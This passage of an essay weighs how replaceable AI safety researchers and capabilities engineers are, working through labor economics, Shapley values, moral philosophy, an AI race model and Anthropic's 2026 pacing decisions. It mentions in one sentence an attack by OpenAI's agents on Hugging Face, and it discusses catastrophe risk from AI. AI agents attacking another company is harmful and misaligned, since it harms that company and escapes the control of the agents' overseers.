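For example, take a field of 1,000 safety researchers in which *D* is 1.5 and *S* is 0.5. One newcomer lowers pay by 0.05 percent. At the lower rate, employers want 0.75 more researchers and 0.25 of an existing researcher leaves, so the field grows by 0.75. This figure is an average. If 1,000 newcomers would create 750 posts between them, each creates 0.75 on average, even if most change nothing and a few lead an employer to hire.

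The answer lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0.5 if the two elasticities are equal. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expects less than 0.5 in banking and consultancy, because workers there can easily move to another industry when pay falls. He expects between 0.5 and 1 in charities, whose staff care a lot about that kind of work and so are less likely to leave. Safety researchers are probably more like charity workers. These figures are educated guesses, because he found hardly any measurements of the elasticities for individual industries.

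Sometimes the number of posts is fixed, however many people apply. Britain has a nearly fixed number of training places for barristers, so one more applicant doesn't lead to one more barrister. The same is true of preparedness work in a government unit with a set number of staff. It could also be true of a safety institute that has a fixed grant and pays everyone on a fixed scale. But if the institute negotiates salaries with the same grant, a 1 percent fall in pay lets it hire 1 percent more people, so *D* is 1. The way an employer sets pay may therefore affect a newcomer's replaceability more than the number of people in the field does.

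At the other extreme, some employers hire everyone who is good enough. *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, an essay by Ben Kuhn, calls this "threshold hiring" and gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. Someone who joins such a firm doesn't take anyone else's place. One commenter replied that Jane Street must have set its threshold somehow, and would presumably raise it as more good people entered finance. Over time, the result might look much like ordinary supply and demand. That seems right for a mature industry, but it would be little help to a safety institute that has to fill a post this year.

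Hiring one more researcher can also add less than one person's work to the field's output. In 2026 a safety institute can spend its money on researchers or on AI systems that write code and run experiments. If it pays for the researcher by buying less AI labour, the field loses the work those systems would have done.

### 80,000 Hours changes its advice

80,000 Hours retreated from the strong version of the argument in 2015. It admitted that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, that people's direct impact was typically near zero. It worried that this had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, "ironically, including at 80,000 Hours", and apologised. It had delayed the correction because it wanted to publish a better analysis first. Todd still had only rough notes for one in 2020, when he discussed them on a podcast.

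In the correction, 80,000 Hours still accepted that we should count what would have happened otherwise, but pointed out that the argument shows only that true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If someone seems to save 100 lives but half of those people would have survived anyway, she still saves 50. 80,000 Hours also kept its claim that donations are hard to replace, since few people give away 30 percent or more of their income.

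In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd suggests that replaceability might cut someone's impact by about 50 percent, and that other uncertainties are usually much larger. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, a 50 percent cut lowers the score by 0.6 points. In MacAskill's example, nine of the ten lives would be saved anyway, which lowers the score by 2 points. Neither reduction is large enough to settle a comparison between problems by 80,000 Hours' own standard. Such reductions matter more to someone choosing between two jobs in the same field, where scale is the same and most of the other uncertainties cancel out.

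### How far behind the runner-up is

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) argues that even when many people apply, whether the runner-up is nearly as good as the winner depends on how ability varies among them. Suppose a typical applicant would produce 100 units of work. In one field, output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 units, so nobody is many times better than anyone else. In another, it follows a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm of output, which gives it a long upper tail. If the employer can rank everyone correctly, the gaps between applicants are roughly as follows.

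| Applicants | Bell curve: winner's lead over runner-up | Long tail: winner's lead over runner-up | Long tail: runner-up's output as share of winner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 units | 190 units | 58% |
| 100 | 5 units | 370 units | 70% |
| 1,000 | 4 units | 640 units | 75% |

If ability follows a bell curve, the best applicant becomes easier to replace as the number of applicants grows. If ability has a long tail, her lead over the runner-up grows with the number of applicants, though it shrinks as a proportion of her output. The absolute lead matters here because it measures how much research the institute would lose if she declined. This assumes that the person deciding whether to accept is the best of the 1,000 applicants. Someone unsure whether to apply is much more likely to be one of the other 999.

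Research output seems to have a long tail, although people dispute how long it is. Employers also report large gaps between their first and second choices for a post. In one survey of leaders in the effective altruism movement, the median estimate of the difference in value was $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. The means were higher, at about $89,000 and $455,000, because some respondents gave very large figures.

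Employers may somewhat overestimate the gap between the person they hire and the runner-up. Interviews and work tests predict later performance only moderately well. If the correlation is 0.5, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above the runner-up will perform only half a standard deviation better on average. A hiring manager who has just spent weeks choosing somebody is also inclined to believe that the choice mattered. I trust the survey's dollar amounts less than its finding that the gap is larger for senior posts.

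### Applicants and vacancies in 2026

By a rough estimate, at least as many people will finish safety research fellowships in 2026 as already do safety research. A fellow who turns down a junior post can therefore usually expect the institute to find a good replacement. But senior researchers are scarce, so an institute that needs someone to lead a team may have no second choice.

Employers seldom publish how many people applied for a safety post or how close the runner-up was. A 2018 hiring round at Open Philanthropy shows that an employer can have many good applicants and still be short of suitable staff. More than a hundred applicants for its research posts had very strong résumés and seemed to share its aims. According to Todd, it gave trials to about 12 people and hired five, even though it could afford more. He took this as a sign that few people could start doing good research immediately,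 though he admitted that he didn't know why it hired so few. Open Philanthropy may have been unable to train and manage more people.

A shortage of managers also strengthens the objection. Koehler suggested to Todd that if the field has only 100 good posts, someone who takes one leaves the runner-up with nothing as useful to do. Todd agreed, but said the runner-up could still take a paid job elsewhere and donate. In 2026 a junior runner-up in safety research may well have no equally useful alternative, while an experienced one will probably have another offer.

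The invented figures below show how much this changes the answer. The newcomer's work in the post is worth 100, and the last column leaves out the value of what she would have done if she had declined it.

| Post | Chance it stays empty if she declines | Runner-up's work in the post | Runner-up's work elsewhere | What the newcomer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher, many trained applicants | 0% | 95 | 5 | 10 |
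| Specialist, a few good applicants | 25% | 80 | 30 | 63 |
| Team leader, hardly any applicants | 60% | 60 | 40 | 92 |

For the specialist post, she adds 100 if it would otherwise stay empty, and 100 + 30 − 80, or 50, if the runner-up would fill it. With a 25 percent chance that it would stay empty and a 75 percent chance that the runner-up would fill it, she adds about 63 on average. All three posts could be in the same small field, so a low head count is a poor guide to whether someone else will do a particular job.

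Some jobs exist only because of the person who holds them. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* mentions civil servants who know a policy area well enough to persuade their department that new work is needed. One reader thought her most useful civil service job would be one she created herself. Such jobs are more common in preparedness work than in established safety teams. If a lawyer persuades a university to start a project on the legal rights of digital beings, there are no other applicants for her job, because it wouldn't exist without her.

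Emergencies also make people harder to replace. Someone who already has a security clearance may be the only person a government can use in the first weeks of a crisis, even if it could find a better candidate in a normal hiring round. The same essay warns that some jobs stay vacant for good reasons. They may be badly paid, exhausting or dangerous, and a person who takes one without finding out why nobody else wants it could do less good over her career.

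A delay in hiring can matter even if a suitable replacement is eventually found. Suppose a safety team takes six months to fill a job that a researcher declined. The team loses her contribution for a sixth of the remaining time if an intelligence explosion is three years away, but for only a sixtieth if it is thirty years away. A person who expects rapid change therefore has more reason to accept a job that would otherwise stay open for a while, and less reason to worry about who would be doing it in 2030.

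Large companies can afford to hire almost anyone who meets their standard for capabilities research. One more able applicant may therefore add close to one person to their workforce, even though thousands of people already do similar work. Her contribution is a small share of the total because the field is crowded, not because she has taken someone else's place.

### When two people would make the same discovery

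Suppose that two safety researchers, Ana and Ben, independently find the same method for detecting deceptive AI, as often happens in science, and that the method is worth 10. Ana's counterfactual impact is 0 because Ben would have found it anyway, and Ben's is 0 because Ana would have. Yet if neither had worked on the problem, the world would have lost 10. If the discovery had instead needed both of them, each would have a counterfactual impact of 10, and two funders who each paid for one of them could both claim the full 10.

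In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such results. A person's Shapley value is the average amount she adds when she joins the project, taken over every possible order in which people could join one at a time. If either Ana or Ben could make the discovery alone, whoever comes first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5. If the discovery needs both, whoever comes second adds 10, and again each gets 5. The values always sum to the total, so nobody counts the same benefit twice.

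People who are easier to replace get less credit, but still get some. Suppose the project also needs a particular funder, while either researcher would do. The three people can arrive in six orders, and the funder completes the project in the four where she isn't first, so she gets 10 × 4/6, or 6.7. Each researcher completes it in one order and gets 1.7. On the counterfactual measure, the funder would get 10 and the researchers nothing.

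Shapley values are useful for dividing a prize, or for stopping two foundations from both reporting the same success, but they can mislead someone choosing a job. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third researcher, Carla, are all working on the method worth 10, and any one of them could find it alone. Each could instead do a separate project worth 2. Carla's Shapley value on the shared problem is 3.3, which looks better than 2. But if she leaves, the three will achieve 12 in total instead of 10. Her counterfactual impact is 0 if she stays and 2 if she leaves, so that measure correctly favors leaving.

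The best arrangement is for two of them to leave, for a total of 14. But all three may reason the same way at the same time. If each assumes that the others will stay, they all leave, nobody finds the method, and the total is only 6. Carla should therefore estimate how likely it is that someone else will do the work, rather than assume it. Staying is worth 10 times the chance that both others leave, so she should stay if that chance is above 20 percent.

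She could also ask Ana and Ben what they intend to do. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people with a job offer to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

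## Whether "someone else will build it" justifies building it

A beneficial job looks less valuable if someone else would do it anyway. In capabilities research, people also use this reasoning to excuse jobs that look harmful. An engineer may believe that smarter-than-human AI could end in catastrophe and still help build it, because she expects others to build it anyway and would rather have careful people in charge. Company heads use the same argument to defend their companies.

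An engineer who thinks the technology is safe doesn't need the excuse that someone else will build it. Neither do most people in safety research and preparedness work, though a safety researcher at an AI company may need that excuse for any of her work that makes the models easier to sell.

### What the excuse assumes

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Someone will build dangerous AI whether or not I take part.
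2. They will build it just as soon.
3. They will be less careful than I would be.
4. My taking part doesn't speed up the race or make anyone else less careful.

**Conclusion:** I may build it, and perhaps I should.

How safely people can assume that dangerous AI will be built without them depends on their role. One engineer among thousands can safely assume that the work would go on without her. The head of a leading company can be less confident, and the heads of all the leading companies together can't assume it at all, because they would be the ones building it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find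 profitable. He adds that Amodei's own company is winning the race. The belief that others will build it is also partly self-fulfilling. If five companies each build because they expect the other four to, each is right about the others, but it doesn't follow that the AI would still be built if all five stopped.

The claim about timing is nearly true of an ordinary engineer, who might speed up her company by a few hours a year. It is less true of the leading company, because if that company quits, the most advanced systems arrive later by roughly the length of its lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, according to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the lead is three months, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk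 each year. If the leader quit, the risk would fall by about half a percentage point, provided the next company is equally careful. A second-place company that quits delays nothing at first, though the leader might then feel less pressure to hurry.

If five companies each enter the race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four are mistaken. The fifth must still stay careful under pressure from investors and customers.

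We can weigh carefulness against speed with a simple sum. Let *w* be the chance that the careful company finishes first, *g* the number of percentage points by which its AI would be safer than a rival's, and *a* the number of points that its presence adds to the risk whoever wins. Entering the race lowers the total risk only if

*w* × *g* > *a*

For example, suppose a rival's AI would carry a 20 percent risk, the careful company's would carry 10 percent, and the careful company has a 40 percent chance of finishing first. Its entry would then lower the risk by 4 percentage points. But if its entry also makes everyone hurry, and this adds 5 points to the risk, the world would be safer without it. If its example makes rivals more careful, the added risk *a* could be negative, and entering would help even if the company never won.

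### George, the bandits and the torturers

Bernard Williams described the problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is an unemployed chemist with a family. An older colleague can get him a post researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to a rival who will pursue the research with more zeal. Anyone who judges acts only by their results will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored the fact that George's opposition to such weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life. In his view, if George must drop that commitment whenever someone else's plans make doing so efficient, his actions are no longer really his own.

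In a companion case, Jim can save 19 captives by shooting one, and if he declines, a soldier will shoot all 20. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, so he accepted that a person may sometimes take part in an evil that would happen anyway. But he objected to treating the answer as obvious.

An engineer who thinks nobody should build superintelligence, but takes a capabilities job at an AI company because a keener candidate would otherwise get it, is in almost exactly George's position. The comparison is weaker for an engineer who thinks AI will cure most diseases if people build it carefully, because that engineer has no commitment against building it to give up.

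Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagines 100 armed bandits who find 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers all go hungry, but each bandit can say he made no difference to anyone, because no villager can notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that we should count each person's share of the harm, even when that share is too small to notice.

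This is a good answer to an engineer who says that one person among thousands is too few to matter. If her work adds one in ten million to the chance of human extinction, nobody could detect the increase, but with 8.2 billion people alive it amounts to 820 expected deaths. It doesn't answer an engineer who says that somebody else would take her place, because a bandit who stays at home saves each villager a bean only if no other bandit replaces him.

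Derek Parfit discussed a closer case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, since the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if that act alone causes none. The acts in the set are those of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In another of his examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel.

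If three companies could each build a dangerous AI and nobody else could, none of them can excuse itself by pointing to the other two. Parfit's principle is less useful against a company that claims to reduce the risk by taking part. Such a company claims to be like Jim, who can save 19 people by killing one, and people can dispute that only by checking whether its participation really reduces the risk.

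### MacAskill on harm and integrity

MacAskill had to answer similar objections because his replaceability argument recommended lucrative jobs, some of which do harm. He defends careers he calls morally controversial, such as working for an oil company or an arms manufacturer, if the person gives away much of the pay. He doesn't extend this defense to careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing or child trafficking.

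MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, who takes a job as a petrochemical engineer and donates to the poor. The company would otherwise hire someone who emits just as much carbon dioxide, so her choice makes some people better off through her donations and nobody worse off. If well-informed poor people could advise her, they would all tell her to take the job. In other careers, such as speculating on wheat, she would change who suffers. MacAskill thinks this can still be acceptable if she doesn't intend the harm and either does less of it than her replacement would have or does far more good through her donations. He compares this with Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them perform badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

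These conditions are hard for a capabilities researcher to meet. A company hires her because it expects her to improve its models faster than the runner-up would. If faster progress is harmful, she does more harm than the runner-up would have, and the better she is at her job, the greater the harm. Schindler avoided this by doing his job badly, but a researcher who tried that would have to deceive her employer and would probably lose her job. If the company hires everyone who meets its standard, no one would have taken her place. She could still meet MacAskill's conditions if she did more good by making the company safer than harm by speeding it up, or if her donations to safety research did much more good than her work did harm.

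MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George's integrity but sees two exceptions. Many young people haven't formed a deep commitment against the job. Others have a commitment against it that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because people who do so usually make climate change worse. If she could reduce climate change by working there, her deeper commitment would be a reason to accept the job. MacAskill gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research.

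The argument that someone else will build it works if an engineer objects only to the risk of catastrophe. If she objects to imposing a risk of death on people who never agreed to it, telling her that others would impose it too doesn't answer her objection.

MacAskill also admits that an idealist's colleagues may corrupt her. He suggests that she announce her intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. An engineer who owns shares in her employer has a similar problem, because she has a financial incentive to believe that its rivals are less careful.

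*If you want to do the most good*, a post on Oxford University's Uehiro practical ethics blog, objects that replaceability could justify anything, even dealing drugs or dropping a nuclear bomb, as long as an equally able candidate is willing and you expect to do slightly less harm than they would. MacAskill thought morally sensitive people couldn't bring themselves to take reprehensible jobs, but the post replies that people who do terrible things usually think of themselves as good. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, built houses and schools, for example. The post also warns that a donor can easily count the lives she saves, while the harm from her job is hard to estimate and feels less personal because she shares responsibility for it with thousands of colleagues.

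In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a limit on who may take replacement into account. A banker may, because bankers cause harm at most indirectly, but someone in a reprehensible job may not, because the job involves acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights. The post's author replied with the example of ten hitmen who kill a man by each giving him a dose of poison that would be harmless alone. All ten have done something reprehensible. Chappell's limit is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether capabilities researchers may take replacement into account. A system that helps people write letters violates nobody's rights, but if its successor has a one in five chance of killing everyone, training that successor looks more like the poisoning.

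Another commenter pointed out that replacement reasoning can't work as a general rule. If an altruist takes a hitman's job to do it more humanely, the hitman won't take the altruist's place at a charity. The same could happen in AI. When a cautious researcher leaves an independent safety institute for an AI company, the less cautious engineer she displaces will probably go to another AI company.

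### How people judge someone who was replaceable

Psychologists have tested whether people see replaceable contributors as less responsible. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) described a village where each ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Participants saw who had helped build a ship and how many other villagers could have done each job, then rated each helper's responsibility from 0 to 100. Half the participants judged gears in a machine instead of people. Each of the three experiments had 100 participants.

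In Wu and Gerstenberg's model, the chance of finding a replacement is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is the chance that a particular substitute would have been available. With three substitutes who are each available three quarters of the time, it is 98 percent. With three who are each available a quarter of the time, it is 58 percent.

Ratings fell as the number of substitutes rose, and the first substitute made the largest difference. In the model fitted to the first experiment's answers about people, the rating is about 88 for someone nobody could have replaced and 60 for someone certain to be replaced. The second experiment varied how busy the substitutes were. A helper with four substitutes received a rating of 63 when all four were usually free and about 70 when all four were usually busy. The third experiment varied how busy the helper had been beforehand, which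 made no clear difference to judgements about people.

So participants assigned replaceable people somewhat less responsibility but left them with most of it. A sizeable minority ignored replaceability altogether. In the first experiment, a model that assigned everyone equal responsibility best fitted the responses of 18 of the 50 participants who judged people.

All the ships in these experiments got built, so the results are direct evidence about credit but only indirect evidence about blame. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern. They cite a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which people were more willing to let a mouse die for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. These findings suggest that working in a crowded field makes people feel less responsible, but they don't show how much responsibility a replaceable person really has. Capabilities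 researchers therefore have a reason to distrust the feeling that they are less responsible.

### A model of the race

Whether a newcomer makes others less careful depends on how rivals respond to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which *n* teams each have a capability *c* drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

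A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself, and that all choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut costs it something only if it would have won anyway, because its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster. That cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

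*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

More teams mean less safety because each team has a smaller chance of winning. A team that probably won't build the AI has little reason to make it safe, but it gains as much as ever from moving ahead. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
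|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams can make the race safer in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut their precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

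Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams follow the same reasoning, but we can use their equations to model a third team that always takes full precautions. If two teams have enmity 1, *μ* is 2, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both take full precautions. When the careful team joins, each of the original two has a smaller chance of winning and lowers its safety to about 0.77. The careful team wins 23 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster rises from 0 to about 18 percent. If an ordinary third team had joined instead, the chance of disaster would have been 33 percent. So the careful team reduces the danger if it replaces another team but increases it if it is an extra one. With enmity at 0.5, adding the careful team would do no harm, because the others would still take full precautions.

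The model also shows how an individual engineer's choice of team can affect safety. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. An engineer who adds 0.1 to the leader's capability raises this to 0.6, but if she adds the same amount to the runner-up's, it falls to 0.4, however careful she is herself.

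These percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues note that real teams, unlike those in the model, have vague information, dislike some rivals more than others and adjust to one another over time. The model also doesn't include when AI gets built, so it can't measure the value of delay. It leaves out laws, customers who prefer a reliable product and safety techniques that one team can copy from another. Anthropic's defence of its existence depends heavily on such copying.

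### How Anthropic defends building AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls facing the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the risks depend on how people build AI, and that with many organisations able to build it, a careful one could improve how the rest behave. He claims that Anthropic, by setting this example, could make AI less dangerous overall than if it had never existed. This claim is stronger than saying Anthropic makes no difference, and it is the right one to defend because it compares the world with Anthropic to the world without it.

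He calls the method a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, attracts talented people with responsible practices that others then have to match, and tells the public about the risks. He denies that this means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. But he admits that the method works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In terms of the earlier sum, he thinks the effect on rivals' safety outweighs the effect on their speed. His evidence is the company's record, which he is not in a neutral position to judge.

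The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the trade-off is bad, especially since a company in second place can still set a good example.

Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a commitment. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and under the new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is understandable, because a company that pauses while others are close behind may just hand them the lead. But it also makes Anthropic's caution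 least dependable in a close race, which is when the excuse that someone else will build it relies on that caution most.

In July 2026, employees at AI companies asked for a different approach in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to improve their models more slowly, in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step and left the other two to agreement with others.

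He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous systems from the weak models of the time. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two spent on safety "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If he is right, a builder can't ignore whether its work makes powerful AI arrive sooner. Whatever Anthropic has done to bring powerful AI forward has left less time for the safety work he now wants more time for.

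In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. He still called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Those are separate objections, and Mowshowitz asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If so, he is building only because others won't stop; otherwise, he is building mainly because he thinks it is good to build.

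### Whether one refusal moves others

Someone else might not build it if one person's refusal changes what others do. Amodei gives some evidence that employees can have this effect. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite a practice just to seem a good fit, which would give the other companies a false impression. Even so, Amodei's account suggests that candidates have more influence if they explain why they declined, because the employer then knows what to change.

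Resignations may work the same way. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that worries about safety went mainstream after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, shortly before Amodei's September essay. But in that essay Amodei gives two other reasons for changing his mind, neither of them the employees' letter. They are the faster pace of AI progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Coxon and the employees may have influenced him, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

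Companies respond to one another, at least when responding requires little of them. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An accord the White House announced later that month recommended similar steps for the industry. But companies can make the same promise more easily than they can keep it, and Mowshowitz reports that they aren't giving evaluators everything their employees can see, partly to protect intellectual property.

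Slowing down requires a greater sacrifice, and the response was weaker. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. OpenAI's leaders published their own statement within hours of Amodei announcing the delay in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, but such a proposal barely constrains OpenAI until somebody turns it into a rule.

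Rivals may also doubt that a delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. The newsletter still argues that something did move, because the company had already mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, and according to UA.News it continued smaller-scale research. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would want better evidence, which embedded evaluators could provide.

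The benefit of a refusal depends heavily on whether others match it. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and delays its next model by six weeks. The most advanced AI arrives six weeks later, and the company still has half its lead. If it delays by six months and nobody else does, its rival overtakes it after three months, and the remaining three only put the rival further ahead. If the rival also delays by six months, the most advanced AI arrives six months later and the leader keeps its lead.

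Amodei concludes that only a law can ensure that most companies comply. He wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. People in preparedness work who help design such a law, or check that companies obey it, could make it less likely that someone will build dangerous AI regardless. A capabilities researcher who justifies her job on the premise that someone will therefore has a reason to support this work, even if her employer would prefer that she didn't.
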